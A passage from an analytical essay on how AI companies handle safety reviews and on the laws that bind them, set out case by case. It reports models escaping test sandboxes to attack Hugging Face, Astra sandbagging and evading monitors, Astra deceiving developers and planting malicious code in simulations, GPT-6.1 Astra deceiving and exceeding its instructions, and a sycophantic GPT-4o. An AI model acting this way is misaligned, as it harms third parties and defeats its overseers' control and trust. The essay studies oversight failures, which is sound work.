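OpenAI replied that the requirement didn't apply. In the system card, it called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that readers could take it to require the safeguards for any internal deployment of a High cyber model. It wrote that it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed the full governance process and had not shown this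 ability in proxy tests. Internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), agreed.

The choice between these readings matters a great deal because, if the requirement did apply, OpenAI would probably struggle to show that it had complied. The company was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but not in real time, and it conceded elsewhere in the system card that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment.

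Even on OpenAI's own reading, its case also has a weakness, because the company had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of computer tasks. Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage cyberattacks, which is some evidence for OpenAI's view.

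OpenAI also treated two uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not measure this well. Applying the same caution to autonomy would have triggered the disputed safeguards.

This case resembles an exemption by scope more than an overrule, because the reviewers agreed with the company that the requirement did not apply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The same release might have been lawful if OpenAI had amended the plan first, so legality can depend on when a company clarifies its rules.

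Even if OpenAI sincerely misread its framework, it may still have violated SB 53, because the law's good-faith exception covers statements, not the separate duty to comply with the framework. If a court decided that the framework required the safeguards, an honest misreading might reduce the penalty without excusing the violation. But a court might accept OpenAI's explanation of its own unclear wording.

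As of early December 2026, neither the Attorney General nor a court had issued a public finding that resolved the dispute. In February, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, Nolan reported. Its later actions arose from other events, including a late September subpoena to OpenAI in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

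The California Attorney General then sued OpenAI in mid-November. The office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without necessary safeguards and monitoring. The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The office announced the case as one about cybersecurity incidents, so even a judgment against OpenAI might not settle the Codex question.

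The Midas Project has since made a second allegation, that OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This allegation may be easier to check, because a court could decide whether a company had published a document without measuring a model's autonomy.

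### Europe's rule against unacceptable risk

The EU comes closer to forbidding a release outright. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that could spread through society. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk and proceeding with a model only if it meets them. If it doesn't, they must first reduce the risk, which may mean restricting or withholding the model.

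Under the Code, an executive therefore cannot judge a risk unacceptable and launch anyway, but can reject the reviewers' view that it is unacceptable, because the company itself decides whether a risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has the same rule. That document is also OpenAI's framework in California, so the state's Attorney General could probably sue if OpenAI broke the rule. Companies that write one framework for both places may therefore give California a stricter rule to enforce than state law requires.

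Criteria set in advance limit an executive only if they are reasonably clear. OpenAI has three defined tiers of capability for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. It describes its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement, and it has not set tiers for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. An executive would have more room to call a risk acceptable in these newer areas.

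The Code also requires a signatory to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report before release. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how the company decided to release the model. OpenAI commits to updating a report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined, and to considering every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update.

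Signatories must also assign responsibility for overseeing and managing systemic risks. At OpenAI, an Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance with the Code, and that subsidiary's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. OpenAI does not explain in its framework what these directors could do if they disagreed with a release that the chief executive had approved.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Under the timetable adopted with the Act, the European Commission could start fining developers of these models on August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. The Commission enforces the Act, not the Code, and a company that departs from the Code can still try to show in another way that it complies with the Act.

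### New York from January 2027

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). By November, the state had opened registration for large developers and the Attorney General had announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

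The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's law almost word for word on release decisions, governance and misleading statements. But it requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. A regulator could use that phrase to challenge a framework that promises only "adequate" safeguards. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so New York's requirements may become more specific.

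The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The higher penalty gives a company somewhat more reason to fix its process after a first bypass, though both amounts are small for a large developer.

### What companies can keep to themselves

California's and New York's disclosure rules do not require a company to reveal that a leader overruled its safety group. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps it took under its framework. The internal reviewers' recommendation is not on the list. A lawyer could argue that a formal finding of inadequate safeguards is one of the "results", but a company could reply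 that the word covers only test results.

The EU Code comes closest to requiring this disclosure, because the Model Report must describe how the company decided to proceed. If a leader overruled the reviewers, an honest account would probably mention their objection. But the Code specifically requires companies to report input from outsiders, not advice from their own staff, and the full report goes to the AI Office rather than the public.

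Incident reports would not usually reveal that a leader overruled a safety review either. Both states define critical safety incidents mainly by deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. They also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but not when this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July attack on Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Even with that change, the law would not require developers to report a release made against safety advice.

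SB 53 also does not require a company to name the person who accepted the risk or to tell its board before a launch, though directors' duties under Delaware company law are a separate matter. Its only record-keeping rule requires a company to keep any information it redacts from its published documents for five years, so the company does not have to keep reviewers' advice that was never part of those documents.

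## Reported cases of reviews skipped, shortened or avoided

Outsiders have learned about disputed reviews mainly from lawsuits, leaks and critics who compared a company's conduct with its published rules. The most detailed evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a 2026 trial in Oakland, California, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the company's charitable purpose. Former employees and directors testified about a review body older than the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

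### The safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft

From 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve new models and features before release. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, testified that the safety board's working methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to The Verge's trial coverage (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

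In late 2022, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the joint board had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes this account, which the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey based on interviews with insiders.

If Hagey is right, Altman said a review had been done when it hadn't. That can do more damage than saying nothing, because a director who hears that the safety board approved everything has no reason to ask about a particular review. Toner found the discrepancy only because she looked further. If the safety board had sent its decisions straight to the directors, they would have seen the discrepancy without having to suspect anyone. OpenAI adopted a rule like this in its 2023 framework and dropped it in 2025.

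Altman may also have made an honest mistake about which features had passed review. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he testified that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings. His motive makes little difference to the fifth question, whether someone able to reverse the decision heard of it in time, because the directors had the wrong information either way. But if the two unapproved features never reached customers, no release bypassed the review, and Altman's only error was in what he told the directors.

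In the second incident, a clearer bypass, Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 to users in India through its Bing search engine before the joint board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team until 2024, described this under oath, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Hagey reported that Altman did not tell the directors. In 2024, Microsoft first denied to the New York Times that the tests in India had used GPT-4, then confirmed that some had used an early version without the board's prior review. It said the board approved them later.

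The public testimony doesn't establish who decided to skip the review. Microsoft ran the test, so a Microsoft manager may have launched it without asking anyone at OpenAI. If so, Altman didn't bypass the review himself, though he should still have told the directors once he knew. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, blames Altman for allowing the test. Responsibility is unclear when two companies share a safety board, because each can assume that the other has asked for approval.

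Campbell objected because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", though she did not think this model posed a huge risk. Her reason is a good one to care about even a harmless bypass, since staff who learn on a weak model that approval can come afterwards will probably remember it when the model is dangerous. thezvi thinks the test did lasting harm because text from Bing's strange early conversations entered the training data of later models. That is plausible but hard to measure.

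### The legal clearance that the lawyer did not give

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described the third incident in a video deposition that the jury watched in May 2026. She said Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth. She answered no, according to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, and Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*.

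Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, and found that his account did not match Altman's. She made sure the model went through the safety board anyway, according to AI Directory's summary of the Verge's report.

By Murati's account, no bypass took place. She says Altman told her the model fell outside the scope of review, but she found that the lawyer who had supposedly exempted it had not. If she had taken his word, OpenAI would have released the model without a review, and almost everyone involved would have believed that the lawyers had approved this. A written exemption signed by the lawyer who granted it would have settled the matter, because a spoken one is easy to invent or misremember.

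Hagey reported the same incident a year before the trial and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. In that account too, the head lawyer denied giving the clearance. The two accounts may not be independent, because thezvi infers from the reporting that Murati was one of Hagey's main sources. If so, the deposition mostly adds that Murati was willing to repeat the story under oath.

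thezvi considers the lie, if it was one, unacceptable, but calls the idea of skipping that review "not crazy". This seems right. The joint board might well have agreed that a cheaper version of a familiar model needed no full review, and Altman could have asked it.

During the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review, Piedmont Exedra reported. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his answer depended on that assumption. If Molo and Murati meant the same model, Murati's sworn statement that the review happened is better evidence than Molo's premise.

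Altman's reported answers to these accounts were general. He testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). When Molo went through accusations by former colleagues and directors, Altman conceded "a breakdown of trust between me and the board" but disputed Molo's descriptions of it. OpenAI also called Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined its board in August 2024, well after these incidents. Kolter said that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety.

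On May 18 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, so the court never had to decide whether Altman misled Murati or the directors. Musk said he would appeal.

Several of the witnesses had reasons to slant their testimony. Murati now runs her own AI company, and Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI. But Murati testified that she had wanted Altman back after the board fired him in 2023, because she thought the directors had not followed a process anyone could trust. That makes it harder to dismiss her testimony about the legal clearance as motivated by a grudge.

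### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on May 13, 2024. Two months later the Washington Post, citing people familiar with the launch, reported that the company had compressed its tests for severe risks into one week. Some of these people complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The tests were an early trial of the company's Preparedness Framework, then five months old.

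OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the company was rethinking how it ran them.

The Wall Street Journal published a harsher account that September. According to its sources, safety staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. The data were incomplete when OpenAI judged GPT-4o safe enough, and a later analysis found that the model exceeded an internal standard for persuasion. In its August 2024 safety report, OpenAI had rated persuasion as "medium", just over the boundary from "low". The framework allowed release at medium, so this rating alone does not mean OpenAI should have withheld the model.

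Whether OpenAI bypassed the review depends on what the review required. The 2023 framework set no minimum testing time, so a team that runs every required test in six days has completed the review. OpenAI cut the review short if the Journal's sources are right that the analysis was unfinished, but completed a rushed review if the preparedness team member is right. Either way, the case differs from that of the 2025 update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, which OpenAI released despite some testers' doubts.

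Planning the party before the review ended suggests that managers assumed the model would pass. Companies have to schedule launches, and the staff who complained also expected it to pass. But reviewers who find a problem on the sixth day of a seven-day schedule must ask for a delay that nobody has planned for, after invitations to the party have already gone out.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had since cut testing times further. Its sources included staff and outside testers, some of whom had only days to examine new models, compared with several months before. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made the work faster and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

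As a rough calculation, suppose testers take 60 days on average to find a particular dangerous ability, and their chance of finding it on any given day stays constant until they do. The chance that they find it within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/60), which is about 95 percent for six months and 11 percent for a week. If automation makes them ten times faster, their chance in a week rises to 69 percent. This partly supports OpenAI's answer, but even a tenfold speedup would not make up for the lost months. Automation is also likely to help least with unexpected dangers, because someone has to think of a danger before writing an automated test for it.

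A chief executive could shorten a review openly. The reviewers would list what they did not have time to test, and the executive would accept the risk of releasing the model with those gaps. For GPT-4o, that list would have been more useful to the directors than a statement that the tests were complete.

### Releases that supposedly needed no report

On April 14, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without the system card it normally publishes for major models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a system card. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, later said that the model added no new ways for users to interact with it and was no more intelligent than o3, another OpenAI model.

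That is a reasonable basis for a lighter review. If o3 can do everything dangerous that GPT-4.1 can, testing o3 covers most of the severe risks. However, OpenAI promoted GPT-4.1 as a big improvement on GPT-4o at writing software, and a model can behave worse than a more intelligent one. Later that month, TechCrunch reported that Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, had found that GPT-4.1, when trained further on insecure code, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions more often than GPT-4o did after the same training.

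OpenAI may have tested GPT-4.1 thoroughly without publishing a report, in which case the omission kept information from customers but not from the person who approved the release. In May, OpenAI opened a public web page for its safety test results, which included some of the missing numbers. OpenAI did not say who decided that the model fell outside the frontier category, or whether that person had seen test results first.

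In the later dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could at least point to the SAG's agreement with its reading of the rules.

The dispute over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about what counted as "public" deployment. Anthropic was required to publish a risk analysis of a significantly more capable model once it "publicly" deployed that model. On April 7, 2026, it announced Mythos, which had strong cyberattack skills, and limited access to selected organizations that would use it for defence. Anthropic published the risk analysis the same day, but some partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

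*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that the duty to publish one began with the first outside users. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 additional organizations around the time of the announcement, and its safety report treated that limited release as enough to require a risk discussion. The paper questions why access for those organizations would count as public when earlier access for partners such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services did not. An attack through one of these companies could reach much of the internet.

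The critic guessed that Anthropic might defend itself by saying the wider release in April was the public one. A better defence is that companies need outsiders to try a model before its launch. If giving a model to a handful of testers counted as public deployment, Anthropic would have to publish its analysis before those testers had contributed to it. That argument would justify access for testing, but it is weaker for partners who were already using Mythos in their security work. The two uses overlap, though, when that work consists of looking for software flaws.

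The critic also considered whether Anthropic had missed a second deadline. The company began using Mythos internally on February 24. Under its policy, it had 30 days to publish an analysis after "determining" that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. If it had made that determination on the first day, the analysis would have been due in late March. But the policy set no deadline for the determination, so a company could delay publication by waiting to make one.

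The critic asked Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model, which concluded that the most natural reading put Mythos within the rule. The critic was less sure, because Anthropic had rated one relevant risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and "significant" could refer either to the size of the risk or to the increase. The ambiguity probably did little harm in this case, but with a more dangerous model, it could matter a great deal whether Anthropic classified the model before its staff started using it or a month after.

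The critic thought most of this was nitpicking, but worried that it might reveal an inability to "create and follow a checklist". That worry seems fair, because Anthropic could have defined public deployment in one sentence before it had a particular model and group of partners in mind.

### A security rule narrowed before a launch

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. Because Anthropic could not rule out that the model would substantially help people trying to make biological or chemical weapons, it applied a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included a standard for keeping thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

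Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed that standard. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company no longer had to protect the weights against "sophisticated insiders", which covered employees who had, or could request, lasting access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, criticized the company for weakening the requirement so soon before it applied. He pointed out that a large share of Anthropic's technical staff might have such access.

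Anthropic can make a reasonable case for the amendment. An engineer who works with the weights every day is much harder to stop than a criminal from outside, and requiring protection against both may delay defences that would stop most thieves. The old version also excluded some of the most capable attackers, such as states that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic published the new text and a description of the change before the launch, and the amendment needed the board's approval.

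Anthropic has not published a dated assessment of whether its defences met the old security standard in April. If they did, the amendment made no difference to the launch, but if they fell short, the company changed the requirement because it was about to fail it. The directors who approved the amendment should have asked for such an assessment, because without it they could not tell whether they were correcting a badly drafted rule or excusing a failure.

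Greenblatt could make this criticism within days because Anthropic had published both versions. The company deserves some credit for that, although its customers could hardly have compared two long policy documents in the week before a launch.

### Three days late

Anthropic itself reported much smaller lapses in October 2024, when it published a new version of its policy. The old version required a round of tests every three months, and the company had finished one round three days late. It had also replaced some tests named in the policy without first amending it, and had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering.

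Anthropic wrote that it had used the three days to improve the tests, that the replacements were more accurate, and that its models were still well short of the danger thresholds. These are the company's judgements of its own mistakes, but they are specific enough for a critic to dispute. The omitted techniques deserve more attention than the delay, because three extra days rarely matter, while leaving out techniques can make a test underestimate a model.

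Nobody seems to have overruled a reviewer or hurried a launch here, so most of the five questions hardly apply. The disclosure matters more as a comparison, because a company that reports a three-day delay makes it easier for its staff to report a three-week one.

### What outsiders can answer

In the table, the questions about GPT-4.1, Mythos and the security standard concern the ruling or amendment rather than the release.

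| Case | Was the review finished? | Did the decider have authority? | Did the decider see the advice or results? | Were there written reasons beforehand? | Did someone able to reverse it know in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 features, 2022 | For one of three, according to Hagey | Unclear | Unclear | None known | No, the directors had a wrong account |
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | No | Unclear, with two companies involved | There was no advice yet | None known | No, according to Hagey |
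| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Yes, according to Murati | The lawyer denied granting the exemption | Unclear | None known | Yes, Murati sent the model to review |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Disputed | Yes, under the framework | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| GPT-4.1, 2025 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Public explanation only when reporters asked | Not public |
| Security standard, 2025 | Not public | Yes, with board approval | Not public | A short published description | Yes, the board |
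| Mythos early access, 2026 | Internal review not public; published analysis came later | Probably, since a company officer interprets the policy | Not public | None known | Not public |

Outsiders know least about whether the person who decided to release saw the advice and wrote down reasons, though some of these companies may have excellent records. If OpenAI's chief executive read a full list of untested risks before launching GPT-4o and explained in writing why they were tolerable, the launch was far more defensible than it appears from press reports. The company could release such a memo, with the sensitive parts removed, with little harm to itself.

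### Why a list of cases gives no rate

These cases became public because the people involved fell out, or because a company had published enough for a critic to notice the problem. A bypass that suited everyone involved would probably have stayed secret. Hagey's sources had been through a failed attempt to remove a chief executive. Murati, Campbell and Toner testified because one former partner sued another over a charity, more than three years after the first incident. The people who told reporters about GPT-4o were unhappy with how the launch had gone.

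Nobody can therefore work out from the reported cases how often companies skip reviews. Suppose the public knows of four real bypasses. The true total would be about eight if half of all bypasses come to light, but about eighty if only one in twenty does. Outsiders would also need to know how many reviews companies completed properly, and those reviews rarely make the news.

Comparisons between companies are just as unreliable. OpenAI appears most often partly because it went through a public power struggle and then a trial at which its former leaders had to answer questions under oath. Musk's side called Campbell as a witness, but she conceded that she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. Anthropic's two disputes arose because it publishes detailed rules and dates. A company with vague rules, or none, gives critics nothing to compare its conduct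 with, so it may appear to have a better record.

It is also hard to tell from these cases whether leaders bypass reviews more often than they overrule them. Newspapers are unlikely to report an overrule that follows the rules, since it may result in little more than a memo on file.

A few cases can still support conclusions that do not depend on how common such incidents are. The India test shows that companies do not always wait for their safety boards. Murati's testimony, if accurate, shows how one colleague can expose a false claim of exemption by checking it.

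Companies also influence which cases emerge, because dismissing someone, even on good grounds, can frighten the people who remain. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the company's safety bodies that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They denied being the source of a leak to the press. OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to an alleged breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

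Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly too strong, because the Oakland trial also made some information public, but such trials are rare. A drop in reports of skipped reviews at OpenAI in 2027 could therefore mean that the company has become more careful or that its employees have become more reluctant to speak out.

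## Reported cases of safety advice rejected or followed at a cost

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some of the company's own testers had doubts before the launch. OpenAI disclosed those doubts itself a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explained why the company had launched anyway and described the decision as "the wrong call".

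### The testers who thought the model felt off

OpenAI had put the update through automated tests, safety checks and an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which they called a "vibe check". The automated results looked good and the users liked the update, but some of these staff said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of their comments, then launched it because of the users' reactions.

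The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the tests "overrule those vibe checks" (Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*). The word "overrule" is fair in its everyday sense, but OpenAI probably did not overrule a safety group. The testers who commented were model designers, and some were worried about tone and style. None of them explicitly mentioned sycophancy, and OpenAI does not describe any of them as recommending against the launch. The safety checks that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so a complaint about the model's personality had no formal standing.

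The people who decided to release the update at least knew about the doubt. OpenAI has not named them, and it published its reasons only after the update had failed.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concludes that OpenAI released the update prematurely, partly because it had no test for sycophancy. More time alone might not have helped. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it now believes weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. It also used such ratings to judge A/B tests, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well however long the tests ran.

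A rough calculation shows why the testers' comments deserved more weight. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers complain about 60 percent of the faulty updates and 20 percent of the sound ones. A complaint then raises the chance of a fault from 10 to 25 percent. A good A/B result should lower that figure only if users like faulty updates less than sound ones, which may not be true when the fault is flattery.

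Besides changing its tests, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and flaws in a model's personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good and the only evidence was a tester's judgement. A tester with the same vague unease would then have a recognised way to object.

### Two employees' emails about monitoring

Two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures. Months later, its models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. The New York Times saw the messages and reported the exchange in September 2026. The story also ran in Business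 Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

The executives did answer, so "ignored" isn't quite accurate. But as the Times described it, their answer was about the schedule and did not dispute that the monitoring was inadequate. Similarly, in the second Heron memo, the chief executive agrees with the reviewers about the danger but launches because of a competitor.

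OpenAI's later statements partly support the employees. In August, OpenAI conceded that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or test in which models used tools. It also said that tests it ran afterwards indicated that the safeguards already on its products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, the company had working safeguards but had not used them on the runs that went wrong.

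It would still be unfair to judge the executives on this exchange alone. Senior managers at a company like OpenAI probably receive many warnings, and reporters have good reason to look for the one that came before a disaster. A fair assessment would need the full emails and some idea of how many similar warnings were not followed by harm. The Times did find a second sign of carelessness. Independent researchers discovered bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and said the company at first disregarded their reports.

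Two employees wrote the emails to their bosses. The emails were not a safety review, so rejecting them did not overrule one. OpenAI's framework would have required the company to document the same points if the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had made them in a recommendation, but it did not guarantee this for the employees' emails.

OpenAI has since introduced a monitoring system that alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. For these alerts, the people who want to continue have to show that it is safe, whereas in the earlier exchange the employees had to persuade executives to slow down.

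### What OpenAI paused for Astra

After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, OpenAI began a two-week training pause that covered some of Astra's training. The company had not yet rated Astra's cyber capabilities as Critical. After concluding on August 6 that it could not rule out Critical capability, OpenAI also paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules.

OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18. The company restarted a large run on August 28, once the new requirements were in place, and four days later announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It resumed training while the evidence of danger was getting stronger. That can be reasonable if the protections improved faster than the danger grew, as OpenAI says they did.

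The delay was expensive, though OpenAI gave no figure and cited only "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described it as possibly the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the wider slowdown days after Anthropic had insisted its own precautions were good enough to carry on, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has little reason to delay its best model just to look careful, though some investors may like to see caution.

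The LessWrong essay *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* doubts that such pauses will mean much if OpenAI can train most of a better model within a week. This is a good objection to a pause that only adds delay. A pause is more useful if engineers use it to isolate test environments and extend monitoring, because those protections will still be in place when the next model arrives.

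In its August and September posts, OpenAI attributes every decision to "we", so readers can't tell who ordered the pause or on whose advice. The company clearly responded to evidence, since it cites evaluations and expert assessments, but it is less clear whether it followed its reviewers' advice. The SAG might, for example, have wanted the large run to stay on hold until October. In that case, the August 28 restart overruled the SAG, even though the decision looked cautious from outside.

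### The reasons for releasing Astra

OpenAI did publish detailed reasons for going ahead with the release. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built "honeypots", tempting but forbidden shortcuts, into very hard security tasks. Sol went for them in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. Only a small group of testers would initially get access to the most advanced cyber features.

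OpenAI disclosed that Astra could deliberately underperform in a test without its monitors detecting it, and could sometimes get past them when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. The company judged this weakness acceptable for now because the failures came mostly from tests in which staff had told the model to evade monitoring, and because Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

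Outsiders can check an argument like this, and some of the evidence soon contradicted it. On September 28, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. In these simulations, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and slipped malicious code into open-source projects. It often appeared to know it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. But one of the institute's researchers pointed out that it also attacked targets it had described as real.

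The two sets of tests measured different things, so the institute's result does not prove OpenAI's wrong. But it does weaken a claim OpenAI partly relied on, that Astra stays within its limits more reliably than Sol. On September 9, OpenAI had already expanded the caveats in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, though this would have been more useful at the release on September 3.

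### The model that OpenAI cancelled

On the day the institute published its findings, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

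Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that GPT-6.1 was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 at handling tasks without human help. Deception matters more in a model like this than in one that answers one question at a time, because a customer who leaves a model alone for hours has few chances to notice that it has exceeded its instructions.

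In 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and they did not usually block a launch directly. After the sycophancy episode, it promised that deception could block a launch. The cancellation is consistent with that promise, although no public evidence shows that the promise caused it.

OpenAI lost a launch and some training work by cancelling the model. It cancelled the day before DevDay, its event for software developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic, Jackson noted. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before, so it still had plenty of new products to sell. It also plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it kept most of what it had paid for. Withholding the original Astra permanently would have been a much harder test of its willingness to take safety advice.

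Jain's public explanation suggests that the safety staff supported the cancellation, but it doesn't show whether Jain recommended cancelling, made the decision, or was explaining the chief executive's decision. If the chief executive had cancelled GPT-6.1 after the reviewers cleared it, that would technically be an overrule too, though few people would object.

Jackson praises the decision but objects that no private company should make it, because its competitors have strong incentives to release whatever they can. The objection has more force for the next release than for this one, since a regulator adds little when a company has already decided to hold a model back. A regulator would matter if the tests were equally worrying and the company wanted to release the model anyway.

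### Anthropic's risk reports as records of a decision

Anthropic writes down its reasons for proceeding in more detail than OpenAI does in its posts. Its first Risk Report under the current generation of its policy appeared in February 2026 and concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Anthropic rated four dangers:

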